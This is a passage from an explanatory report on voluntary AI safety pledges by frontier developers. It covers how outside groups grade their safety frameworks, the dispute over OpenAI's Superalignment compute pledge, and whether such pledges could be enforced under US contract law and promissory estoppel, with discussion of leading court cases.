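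Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI used a narrower and more detailed method. They scored only the text of the frameworks, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could raise their scores a great deal just by copying each other.

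The different methods give noticeably different impressions. Anthropic's framework got a B- from the institute's reviewers but only about a third of the available marks from SaferAI, although the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators to organize its evidence. Cohere scored 43 percent on the White House commitments, five times its SaferAI score. These results may all be correct, because a company can keep an undemanding promise with a document that has very little detail, and SaferAI gives low marks to such documents.

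The groups agree more about what the frameworks lack. The Future of Life Institute found that frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. They concluded that this language makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments, which limits any grading system.

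### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

One of the best-known accusations of a broken promise concerns a numerical pledge by OpenAI. On July 5, 2023, the company announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. "Compute" means computing power, which AI researchers need for almost any large experiment.

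Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported a few days later, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

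This looks like a clear breach, though the pledge's wording makes that harder to judge. The words "secured to date" fix the total as of July 2023. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power then and its supply tripled every year. Three years later it would have 2,700 units, and the 20 it had promised would be less than 1 percent of its supply. People who remember the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power therefore remember a much bigger promise than the company made. It is also unclear whether "secured" includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

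The phrase "over the next four years" could mean at least three things. OpenAI might have promised the team the use of 20 units throughout the period. It might have promised a fixed total of 20 units spread over the period, about 5 a year. Or it might have been free to provide almost nothing at first and most of the total in the final year. According to Fortune, OpenAI never clarified which it meant. On the last reading, it has until July 2027 to keep its promise.

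OpenAI had also promised the computing power to the problem rather than to the team specifically. In the announcement, it described the team as its main bet but said it expected other teams to contribute, so the computing power they used might count toward the total.

Even so, the criticism seems mostly justified. A promise to dedicate resources over four years would lead most people to expect a substantial amount in the first, and the promise became easier to keep as OpenAI's supply of compute grew. By May 2024 OpenAI had fallen well short of that expectation. Only the company has the figures needed to judge whether it will have broken the literal promise by July 2027.

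In July 2024, after five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, Altman described it differently. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This version sounds more generous because it isn't limited to the computing resources OpenAI had in 2023, but it also covers much more than research on controlling superhuman AI. "Safety efforts" could include filtering harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

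### What followed when companies fell short

None of these episodes led to a fine or a court order. The consequences were mostly informal:

- *Criticism and corrections.* Google published a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro in late April 2025, after experts had criticized the first one as too thin. xAI finished its framework after The Midas Project and journalists pointed out that it was late. In both cases the company may have been planning to do so anyway.
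- *Departures.* Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI. Losing a prominent researcher to a competitor is a real cost, but it also removed one of the people inside OpenAI most likely to insist on the pledge.
- *Questions from lawmakers.* The senators' letter got OpenAI to restate its pledge. In September 2024 William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own.
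- *Bad grades.* OpenAI's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute fell from C+ to C between the winter of 2025 and July 2026, and xAI's fell from D to F. xAI also stopped answering the institute's survey, which suggests that a company can respond to a bad grade by disclosing less.

These consequences work best when a company has failed to publish a document, since it can publish one quickly and everyone can see that it has. They work less well when the company has failed to spend money or slow down, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it has since done so.

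Companies have also kept some commitments that required considerable sacrifice. OpenAI's partial pause in 2026 is one example, although critics dispute whether it went far enough. Anthropic limited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Future of Life Institute reports that the company gave up a Pentagon contract rather than agree to unrestricted use. Reporters later asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate Anthropic's "red lines" because a human had made the final decision. The limits Anthropic defended were therefore narrower than many people would assume.

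### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

When the Seoul commitments appeared, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that voluntary commitments were useful but insufficient, because companies could violate them without serious repercussions and the profit motive would weaken even good intentions. The Center thought advocates were getting less and less from campaigning for such policies and should put most of their energy into binding law.

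A reader commented under the newsletter that breaking a commitment is harder than this suggests. The reader argued that a company would damage its reputation, face legal risks, and struggle to dismantle the teams and procedures it had created to keep the promise. OpenAI's quick dissolution of the Superalignment team is evidence against the last point, at least for a small team that depends on its leaders.

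Wildeford made a more ambitious case for voluntary commitments, as an early stage of regulation. Good rules are hard to write for a technology that few people understand. If companies try out a practice, lawmakers can see whether it works before they require it, and the government can step in if too few companies adopt it. But Wildeford also worried that AI was advancing too fast for this process, and that a first major failure might be too severe for anyone to learn from. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, similarly called the Seoul commitments an important step forward that would "obviously" need regulation as well, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

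The two sides therefore agree that law is necessary and disagree mainly about whether pledges help to bring it about. There is some evidence that they do. Stelling and colleagues point out that California and the European Union now have rules that refer to the safety frameworks companies first wrote voluntarily. Lawmakers would have found it harder to require such documents if nobody had produced one.

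However, companies meanwhile weakened their most demanding promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The retreat is also a problem for Wildeford's argument, because a law requiring a company to follow its own framework can't enforce a promise the company has removed.

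## Is a published safety pledge a contract?

The obvious way to ask a court to enforce a pledge is to sue for breach of contract. American contract law comes mostly from court decisions. Judges often rely on a summary of those decisions, the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), by the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and professors. The *Restatement*'s first section (reproduced in the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law*) defines a contract as a promise or set of promises "for the breach of which the law gives a remedy", and later sections set out which promises qualify.

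A pledge that a company has only published on its website probably isn't a contract, mainly because nobody gave the company anything in exchange for it. Vague wording is a less serious obstacle. No published court decision seems to settle whether an AI developer's safety framework is a contract, so both conclusions are inferences from cases about such things as land sales, personnel manuals and patents. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned what the company had allegedly promised a donor, not a pledge it had only published.

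### Promises and intentions

Under section 2 of the Restatement, a promise is an expressed intention to act, or not to act, in a specified way, made so that the other person is justified in thinking the speaker has made a commitment. This depends on how a reasonable listener would understand the words, whatever the speaker privately meant. "We hope to pause" is normally a statement of intention, while "we will pause" is normally a promise.

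Some AI pledges pass this test easily. Outside readers took Anthropic's old commitment on dangerous models at face value, and theaimonitor called it "a clear promise" in *The Voluntary Brake*. The goals in Anthropic's current Frontier Safety Roadmap would fail because the company explicitly declines to commit to them.

The 2026 Joint Commitment is harder to classify. Under section 21, people can make a contract without thinking about its legal consequences, but they can also prevent one by showing that they don't want legal consequences. News reports described the agreement as "morally binding". That phrase could prevent a contract if a court took it to mean morally but not legally binding.

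A company can make a binding promise to people it has never met. In 1892 an English court enforced an advertisement by the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company, which had offered £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill had bought the smoke ball, followed the directions and fallen ill. She won because she had done what the advertisement required, whereas most safety pledges don't require their readers to do anything.

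### What the company receives in return

In contract law, *consideration* is what someone gives in exchange for a promise. It can be money, another promise, or an act such as using a smoke ball. It counts only if the person making the promise sought it in exchange and the other person gave it because of the promise.

A safety pledge can help an AI developer attract staff, customers and investors. But a general gain in reputation isn't consideration, because no particular person gave it in exchange for the pledge. Similarly, a company that announces a large donation to a museum may gain admirers, but those admirers can't sue if the company doesn't donate.

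Pledges to governments come closer to an exchange, since one could argue that the companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 were offering good behavior in return for lighter regulation. But the White House did not promise this, and the commitments were to lapse once regulations replaced them, so the government seems to have remained free to regulate at any time.

### Discretion and good faith

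Another objection is that a pledge leaves too much to the company's judgment. An *illusory promise* has the form of a promise but leaves the speaker free to perform or not, as in "I will buy your house if I feel like it". Under section 77, such a promise generally can't be consideration for another person's promise.

The California Supreme Court's *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958) shows that a promise can be binding even if it leaves the person who made it a lot of discretion. Peter Mattei, who was planning a shopping center, agreed to buy Amelia Hopper's neighboring land for $57,500. He paid a $1,000 deposit and had 120 days to complete the purchase, but only if a real estate firm obtained leases for the shopping center that were "satisfactory to the purchaser". Hopper backed out before the time was up, and the trial judge let her, reasoning that Mattei had never really committed himself to buying.

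The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It explained that if a contract depends on someone's satisfaction with commercial quality or mechanical performance, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it depends on taste or judgment, the person only has to decide honestly. The court put Mattei's leases in the second category because a buyer would have to weigh their length, the rent, the tenants' finances and many other factors. His promise was not illusory, because the duty to decide honestly meant he couldn't reject good leases just because he had lost interest in the land.

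Judges can also fill in a promise that the parties left out. In *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon* (1917), a fashion designer had given Otis Wood the exclusive right to sell her designs and endorsements in return for half of the profits. When he sued her for endorsing goods without telling him, she replied that he had never promised to do any work. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for a 4–3 majority of the New York Court of Appeals, acknowledged that the contract stated no such promise. But he reasoned that she would earn nothing unless Wood made an effort, so both sides must have understood that he would make a reasonable one.

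Suppose an AI developer puts the sentence "we will pause unless we judge the safeguards adequate" into a contract with a paying customer. Under the reasoning in *Mattei*, this promise is not illusory, because the developer must pause unless it has honestly judged the safeguards adequate. It would break the promise if it continued training without considering the question, or if its leaders privately thought the safeguards inadequate but approved them because a rival was about to launch. It would probably not break the promise if it honestly but wrongly judged the safeguards adequate.

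A court would probably ask only about good faith, because the adequacy of a whole set of safeguards depends on the model's abilities, the likely attackers and how much risk is acceptable. That makes it more like Mattei's leases than like a single filter with a measurable failure rate. The customer might argue for the stricter, reasonable-person test, since a safeguard either stops attackers or doesn't, and that argument is plausible for a single filter. Under the good-faith test, internal documents would be important evidence, especially if executives had overruled their own safety staff without giving reasons.

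Weaker wording would give the customer much less. A promise that the developer "may" pause would commit it to nothing. Anthropic's statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in some situations might oblige it to seriously discuss pausing, but not to reach any particular decision.

These cases don't help someone who has no contract. Mattei had put down a deposit and agreed to pay for the land, and Wood had taken on an exclusive agency. The duty of good faith governs how people carry out a contract, so it can't turn a published pledge into a contract.

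### Employer policies

The closest analogy to a safety framework is probably a policy that an employer writes on its own and distributes to staff. The New Jersey Supreme Court considered such a policy in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985). Richard Woolley, an engineer, joined the drug company without a written contract. About a month later he received its personnel manual, which set out the grounds for dismissal and the steps managers should take first. The company fired him in 1978, and he argued that it had ignored the manual.

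The court held that a jury could treat the manual as an offer, even though the company described it as a statement of its "philosophy". Employees accepted the offer by continuing to work when they were free to leave. Their work was the consideration, and they didn't have to prove that the manual was their reason for staying. It didn't matter that the company could revise the manual, or that the manual left out other terms of employment. The company was responsible if the manual was unclear. An employer that didn't want to be bound could include a prominent statement that it was promising nothing.

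Like the employer in *Woolley* with its manual, an AI company prepares its safety framework carefully, presents it as official policy and expects staff to follow it. The court's reasoning may extend beyond dismissals, because New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions treat *Woolley* as an application of basic contract principles, not a special rule for employment.

But even a binding policy may not last, and developers usually reserve the right to revise theirs. The most relevant case on this is *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), decided by the Supreme Court of California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

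In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell promised its managers that it would find them other positions if it eliminated their jobs. It said it would keep this policy "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. The company warned managers in January 1990 that the policy might not last, announced in October 1991 that it would end, and ended it in April 1992. Sixty former managers sued, though all but eight had signed away their claims.

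The court ruled four to three for Pacific Bell. It held that an employer can end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits employees have already earned. It also held that managers who kept working had accepted the new terms. Courts in most of the states that had considered the question took a similar view, although some, including Arizona's, required employees to agree to the change.

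The judges disagreed mainly about the condition in Pacific Bell's policy. The majority thought that nobody could reasonably measure a "material" change to the business plan, so the condition set no definite end date and the company could withdraw the promise. Chief Justice Ronald George, dissenting, replied that the policy itself had explained the phrase as meaning "a serious financial situation", not an "easy out", and that Pacific Bell had chosen not to argue that such a situation existed. On the majority's view, the promise was binding despite the vague condition, but the vagueness made it much easier to end.

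*Asmus* also limits a company's power to revise its promises. The court wrote that an unqualified right to change a contract would make the contract unenforceable, but that a right subject to limits such as fairness and reasonable notice would not. A court that treated Anthropic's policy as a contract might therefore read a notice requirement into it, even though the policy states none.

Anthropic would have a weaker case than Pacific Bell on notice. Pacific Bell kept its promise for about six years and gave almost six months' formal notice. Anthropic made its promise to pause in September 2023 and removed it 29 months later without comparable warning to the public. Employees had more warning, since many had access to early discussion of the change.

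The analogy with employer policies has two important weaknesses. Customers and the public, unlike employees, did not give work in return for the promise. The employer policies also concerned the employees' own jobs. In *Woolley* the court emphasized that job security matters more to workers than almost anything else an employer can offer. A pause in AI development would protect an Anthropic engineer no more than anyone else, so a court might not regard it as a term of the engineer's employment. A promise not to punish staff who report safety violations would fit the analogy much better.

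### Outsiders who benefit from a promise

Someone who isn't a party to a contract can sometimes enforce it as a *third-party beneficiary*. Under section 302 of the Restatement, giving the third party a right to performance must be an appropriate way to carry out what the contracting parties intended. Benefiting from the contract isn't enough. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the California Supreme Court required that benefiting the third party be a motivating purpose of the contract, and that a lawsuit by the third party fit the contracting parties' reasonable expectations.

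Factory workers in five countries, including China and Bangladesh, brought this kind of claim in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2009), and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied that approach. Wal-Mart's contracts required its suppliers to follow local labor laws and meet other basic standards. They also stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor compliance. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart had monitored badly, that only 8 percent of audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that inspectors were under pressure to write favorable reports.

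The court dismissed the case without a trial. It concluded that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect, even though "will undertake" sounds like a promise. The phrase appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set out consequences for a supplier that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The suppliers had promised decent conditions, but Wal-Mart hadn't, so the workers had no claim against Wal-Mart based on that promise.

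A company may therefore publicly call something a commitment and still have no legal obligation to the people it claims to protect. The case also suggests that a court would look closely at where a pledge appears and whether breaking it has consequences. Most safety frameworks specify no penalty for developers for breaking them.

### Why a "reasonable" royalty was enforceable

The same appeals court reached the opposite result in *Microsoft v. Motorola* (2015). Motorola owned patents that manufacturers needed to follow two technical standards, one for wifi and one for video compression. It had promised the organizations behind the standards that it would license the patents on "reasonable" and nondiscriminatory terms. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25 percent of the price of every product that used the patents. Microsoft sued for breach of contract, although Motorola had made its promise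 to the standards organizations, not to Microsoft.

The organizations had given no formula for a reasonable royalty, so the trial judge worked one out. After hearing 18 witnesses, he considered what the two companies would have agreed to in a negotiation, given each patent's contribution to the standard and the available alternatives. For the wifi patents, he set a rate of 3.71 cents per unit and a reasonable range of 0.8 to 19.5 cents. On a $200 game console, Motorola's demand would have been $4.50, about 120 times the judge's rate and 23 times the top of his range.

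A jury then found that Motorola had broken its duty of good faith and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million. Most of this covered the cost of moving a distribution center out of Germany, where Motorola was trying to block Microsoft's sales. The appeals court upheld the verdict.

This case also illustrates certainty, the remaining element of a contract. Under section 33, terms are certain enough if they give a court a basis for deciding whether someone broke the contract and what remedy to grant. The top of the judge's range was 24 times the bottom, so "reasonable" was still quite vague even after a trial. But Motorola's demand was so far outside the range that the exact boundary hardly mattered.

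Several other features of the case made the promise enforceable:

- *An exchange.* One of the organizations would not include a patent in its standard unless the owner promised to negotiate licenses. Motorola gained a large potential market in return for its promise.
- *Identifiable beneficiaries.* The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington quoted a typical declaration in which Motorola promised licenses to "an unrestricted number of applicants". The purpose of the promise was to let companies like Microsoft use the patents.
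- *No dispute about the basics.* In an earlier order, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that Motorola accepted both that it had a contract with the organizations and that Microsoft was a beneficiary.
- *A way to measure the promise.* Companies buy and sell patent licenses, so the judge could use evidence about prices and established methods of valuation. Microsoft could also prove its losses in dollars.

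AI pledges have few of these features. No standards organization required Anthropic or OpenAI to publish a safety framework in return for access to a market. There is also no market price for adequate safeguards. A court might instead compare a company's precautions with its own published standards and with what competitors do. Those comparisons would probably be enough to identify an extreme case, such as a developer that promised adequate monitoring and did none.

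The remedy is a bigger problem, because if a developer wrongly fails to pause and no disaster follows, nobody has an obvious financial loss. A claimant would have to ask a judge to order the pause, and judges can refuse such an order if supervising it would be too burdensome. Somebody would have to decide which training runs counted and when the safeguards were good enough to resume.

### Testing Anthropic's promise to pause

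Suppose three people wanted to enforce Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety procedures fell behind its models: a business customer, an employee who joined in 2024 partly because of the policy, and a member of the public.

All three people could probably show that the commitment was a promise, since it committed Anthropic to a specific action in specific circumstances. It also left Anthropic less discretion than a promise to pause unless it judged its safeguards adequate, because the policy described the procedures for ASL-3 and a court could compare Anthropic's conduct with that description. A promise would be harder to show for the higher levels, which were largely undefined. The three people's cases would differ on the other elements.

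| | Customer | Employee | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consideration | Paid fees, but for the use of a model | Worked for Anthropic, arguably in return for the policy among other things | Gave nothing |
| Right to sue | Only if the promise was part of the customer's contract | Yes, if the policy was part of the employment contract | Only as the intended beneficiary of someone else's contract |
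| Provable loss | Probably none | Small or none | None, unless a model caused harm |
| Likely result | Fails | Weak but arguable | Fails |

The customer paid for access to Anthropic's models, not for a promise to stop making new ones. Business software contracts also often include a clause making the written terms the entire agreement, which makes it hard to add a promise from elsewhere on the company's website. And a pause would have made the customer wait longer for a better model.

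The employee has the best claim. Under *Woolley*, continued work can be consideration for a policy that nobody negotiated, and some Anthropic staff had described the policy to others as binding. The claim would be stronger if a manager had used the policy to recruit the employee. But Anthropic could answer that the policy was about its models, not the terms of anyone's job. Under *Asmus*, it could also argue that it was free to end the policy and that staff who stayed after February 2026 had accepted the new one. An employee who proved a breach would still have to show a loss, which would be difficult if they held Anthropic shares that had risen in value.

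The member of the public gave Anthropic nothing and so must rely on a contract between Anthropic and somebody else, and the only plausible one is the employee's. The policy was certainly meant to protect the public, which helps meet the motivating-purpose requirement. But it is hard to believe that Anthropic and its engineers expected their employment contracts to let any member of the public sue.

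Each of them would also have to prove a breach. Critics have mainly objected that Anthropic dropped the promise, but dropping it would be a breach only if Anthropic had no right to do so or should have given more notice.

### Pledges inside other contracts

The analysis changes if a developer writes a pledge into a contract with a customer, a government or an investor. The customer's payment is then consideration for the pledge as well as for the service, and the parties can agree in advance on a remedy, such as a refund or the right to cancel. Most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how common such clauses are.

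Small differences in wording would greatly affect what the developer must do. If a developer promises a bank that it will follow its safety framework "as amended from time to time", it can still weaken the framework later, as long as it acts in good faith. If it promises to follow the version in force on the day of signing, it needs the bank's consent to do less than that version requires.

The parties can also appoint someone else to interpret a vague term. In October 2025 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's Charter does not provide for such a panel, but Microsoft had a financial interest in whether such a declaration was correct and enough bargaining power to insist on a panel.

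A government could make a pledge a condition of buying a company's models, but members of the public probably still couldn't enforce it. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the California Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit by residents of East Los Angeles against companies that had contracted with the federal government to train and employ people like them. The residents would have benefited from the contracts, but the court found that the government had not intended to give them a right to sue.

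Enforcement would then depend on whether the customer, government or investor wanted it. Wal-Mart could cancel orders from any supplier that broke its labor standards, but the workers alleged that the company knew about frequent violations and let them continue. A customer waiting for a developer's next model may be just as unwilling to make the developer pause.

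## Can someone who relied on a pledge enforce it without a contract?

Most people who read an AI developer's safety pledge give the company nothing in return, so they have no contract with it. Some still act on the pledge, for example by taking a job or choosing a supplier. American courts can sometimes protect them through *promissory estoppel*, a doctrine that can make a promise binding without consideration if someone foreseeably relied on it and injustice would otherwise result.

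Relying on a published safety policy probably isn't enough to make it enforceable without a contract. In two of the closest cases, people who had believed a company's statements lost a great deal and still failed in court, because judges found the statements too vague or accepted the company's interpretation of them. Someone who had received a specific personal assurance would have a much better claim.

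### The elements of promissory estoppel

As Metzger and Phillips recount in *Promissory Estoppel and Third Parties* (1988), nineteenth-century judges generally thought that people who relied on a promise without a contract did so at their own risk. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote in 1884 that the opposite rule would "cut up the doctrine of consideration by the roots". Courts still enforced some of these promises, including those of pensions, gifts of land and donations to charity. In 1932 the American Law Institute turned those scattered decisions into a general rule, section 90 of its first *Restatement of Contracts*.

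Under section 90 of the second *Restatement*, a claimant has to show four things:

- The company made a promise.
- It should reasonably have expected the promise to make the listener, or a third person, do something or hold back from doing something.
- The promise did have that effect.
- A court can avoid injustice only by enforcing the promise.

In an example from the *Restatement*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel*, an employer promises a man who has worked for it for 40 years a pension of $200 a month when he retires. He retires, collects the pension for several years and doesn't look for other work. The employer can't then stop paying, even though the man gave nothing new in exchange for the promise.

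A court can also award less than the company promised. Suppose an uncle promises his niece $100,000 to open a bakery, and she spends $15,000 on ovens before he changes his mind. Some courts would award her the $100,000 she expected, and others only the $15,000 she lost by believing him.

Courts disagree about how definite the promise must be. Metzger and Phillips cite a 1965 Texas decision that enforced a promise even though the agreement lacked important terms. But many other courts have required a clear and definite promise, which is a serious obstacle for anyone relying on a vague pledge.

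### The steel mills and the car plant

In 1977 workers at United States Steel's two aging mills in Youngstown, Ohio heard rumors that the company would close them. The local superintendent told them over a company telephone line that the mills' future was "absolutely dependent upon their being profit-makers". The workers increased their output, and their unions let managers combine jobs and move people to unpopular shifts. In April 1978 a company spokesman told the press that management had repeatedly promised to keep the mills open if they became profitable, and added, "Well, now they are profitable." The company's chairman said much the same on television in June 1979. That November the company announced that it would close both mills, which employed 3,500 people. One worker had just bought a house when he heard the news.

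In *Local 1330, United Steel Workers of America v. United States Steel Corporation* (1980), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states, accepted that managers had campaigned for the workers' help and that the workers had responded "wholeheartedly", but it still ruled against them. The trial judge had given three reasons for doing so: nobody had made a definite promise, the statements came from employees and public relations staff rather than company officers, and the mills had never become profitable. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the chairman's television appearance. The appeals court relied mainly on the mills' failure to become profitable.

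Whether the mills were profitable depended on what "profit" meant. The workers subtracted only the direct costs of making steel from the mills' revenue and projected a surplus of $32.4 million for 1980. The company also subtracted costs such as depreciation, sales and administration, and projected a loss of $9.4 million. The workers pointed out that local managers had used the narrower measure to set the goal and to announce that the mills had met it. The court replied that the workers could not reasonably have expected the company to keep the mills open on that basis, and interpreted "profit" according to normal corporate accounting.

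The trial judge said he might have had to choose a definition if the word had been in a written contract. Because the statements were oral and ambiguous, he thought it was enough that the company's definition was reasonable and nobody had shown bad faith. This seems too generous to the company, which had chosen the word and then told the workers they had succeeded. If a court took the same approach to a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a developer would only need an honest and reasonable definition of its own.

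The second dispute concerned General Motors' Willow Run plant in Ypsilanti Township, Michigan. In 1988 the company asked the township to halve its taxes on $75 million of new equipment for twelve years. The plant manager told a public hearing that, given "favorable market demand", the project would "allow Willow Run to continue production and maintain continuous employment". The township board agreed unanimously. Three years later, after sales of the Chevrolet Caprice fell far below projections, General Motors announced it would move the work to Texas.

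In February 1993 a trial judge ordered General Motors to keep making the cars at Willow Run. Given the company's years of requests for tax breaks, the judge decided that the manager's statement was a promise not to move the work elsewhere. The judge wrote that it would be a "gross inequity" if the company could persuade the community to give up millions of tax dollars and then desert 4,500 workers because production was cheaper somewhere else.

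In *Ypsilanti Township v. General Motors Corp* (1993), the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the trial court's decision. It concluded that the manager had expressed only a hope, with the "hyperbole and puffery" typical of companies seeking a concession. State law required anyone applying for the tax break to certify that the project was reasonably likely to create or keep jobs, so statements about jobs were not evidence of a promise.

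They also thought the township could not reasonably have relied on a promise. At the hearing, the chairman of the county's board of commissioners had warned that General Motors had made no commitment and "might move tomorrow or two years from now". Other speakers agreed, and nobody on the township board contradicted them or made the tax break conditional on the plant staying open.

Michigan courts do enforce clearer promises. In *State Bank of Standish v. Curry*, decided the same year, the Michigan Supreme Court found enough evidence that a bank had made a clear and definite promise to two dairy farmers who had borrowed from it annually, and reinstated a jury's verdict for the farmers.

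### A specific assurance to one person

In the Ninth Circuit's *Barnes v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2009), the promise was much more personal. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her, with nude photographs and her work telephone number, and strangers were coming to her office expecting sex. She wrote to Yahoo repeatedly for several months and got no reply. The day before a local news program was due to cover the story, Yahoo's director of communications called her, offered to "personally walk the statements over" to the staff who dealt with unauthorized profiles, and said that "they would take care of it". Barnes took no further action. The profiles stayed online for about two more months and came down shortly after she sued.

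A federal law prevents courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users post. The Ninth Circuit held that this law blocked Barnes's negligence claim but not a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise. However, the promise would have to be as clear as a contract offer. The court wrote that neither "a general monitoring policy" nor an attempt to help a particular person would be enough.

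The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Barnes had a good claim. According to the Digital Media Law Project, the trial court refused to dismiss the claim in December 2009, which let the case continue but did not establish that Yahoo owed her anything.

The court's comment about general policies was also dicta, meaning it wasn't necessary to decide her case. JOLT Digest quotes Eric Goldman of the Technology and Marketing Law Blog criticizing the opinion for "gratuitous and dangerous dicta". But a judge in the Northern District of California soon drew the same distinction, writing in the *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Briefing* that a claim based on a website's general content policy bore "little or no resemblance" to Barnes's.

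The wording and the audience both helped Barnes. Yahoo's director told her that its staff would do a specific thing for her. The plant manager in Michigan told a public meeting what a project would "allow", which describes an opportunity more than a commitment. The steel company's statement was closer to a promise, but the company made it to thousands of people and included an ambiguous condition. Barnes also had nobody with her to point out that Yahoo wasn't committing itself.

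The amount of reliance explains much less. The steelworkers changed how they worked for two years, while Barnes only waited for two months. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* describes a man who sued a township after spending more than $300,000 in reliance on an ordinance that allowed unlimited permits to grow marijuana. The courts held that he had not stated a viable claim for promissory estoppel.

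Safety frameworks are more like the steel company's statements and Yahoo's general policies than the director's telephone call. Some clauses, such as Anthropic's old promise to pause, are clearer than anything General Motors said. But Anthropic made that promise to the world at large, and a court following *Barnes* might reject a claim for that reason.

### Presuming that a whole market relied

The law professor Jorge Contreras has proposed a way to enforce patent pledges, which companies make publicly but to nobody in particular. Examples include Motorola's promise to offer reasonable licenses and promises not to enforce certain patents at all. Contreras argued in *Why FRAND Commitments are Not (usually) Contracts* (2014) that contract law suits few of these pledges.

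Contreras described a different problem with promissory estoppel in an interview with O'Connor (2013). A company in the wireless industry deals with hundreds of standards and hundreds of thousands of patents, so it would struggle to prove that it relied on one particular pledge.

*A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) proposes adapting a presumption from securities law to pledges. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that a share price normally reflects a company's public statements, so an investor who buys at that price can be presumed to have relied on those statements even without having read them. Under Contreras's proposal, anyone in the relevant market would similarly be presumed to have relied on a pledge and could enforce it, unless the company showed that they had knowingly rejected it.

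The presumption would not make every corporate promise binding. In a related article, *Patent Pledges*, Contreras (2015) argues that a pledge should bind a company that would reasonably expect the pledge to lead others to act. The table shows how this test applies to four kinds of pledge. Contreras wrote about patents, so the AI examples are only analogies.

| Kind of pledge | Main purpose | Should it be binding? | Possible AI equivalent |
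|---|---|---|---|
| Inducement | To get others to adopt a technology | Yes | A promise to business customers to keep certain safeguards |
| Collective action | To get others to make the same pledge | Usually | A promise to pause, meant to encourage rivals to match it |
| Voluntary restraint | To reassure a regulator, a court or the market | Sometimes | Commitments made to the White House |
| Philanthropic | To improve the company's reputation | Seldom | A general promise to benefit humanity |

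The best reason to extend the presumption of reliance to AI is that many safety pledges are meant to influence other people. A promise to pause is much more useful if other developers make one too, which is why companies signed the Seoul commitments together. Developers also benefit when customers and employees trust the industry's safety practices in general, without studying any one company's framework. The presumption would protect people who acted on that trust.

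Pledges to governments are a harder case. Contreras would fully enforce a pledge that a company used to persuade a regulator to approve a deal or drop an investigation. In 2012, for instance, the Justice Department cited promises by Apple, Google and Microsoft when it approved several large patent purchases. The White House made no comparable decision in return for the 2023 AI commitments.

There are good objections to extending the theory. The presumption in securities law works because the share price carries information to people who never read the company's statements. The price a business pays for access to an AI model doesn't do this, because it doesn't automatically change if the developer stops following its safety framework. Contreras would instead require pledges to be fairly common and well understood in the market. Safety frameworks are now common, but the disputes over OpenAI's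 thresholds suggest that even specialists disagree about what they mean.

A presumption of reliance also wouldn't clarify a vague promise or give a claimant a loss that a court could compensate. And it could make a company answerable to a very large number of people. Even for ordinary promissory estoppel, Metzger and Phillips saw a need for limits when people other than the original recipient of a promise rely on it. A developer facing claims from a whole market might publish fewer promises.

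Some patent specialists doubt the theory is necessary. A reader of Contreras's 2014 article objected to creating "a totally new line of law", and Sidak points out in *The FRAND Contract* that courts have already enforced patent pledges as contracts. This objection is reasonable for patent pledges, but not for AI pledges that lack consideration.

### Four possible claimants

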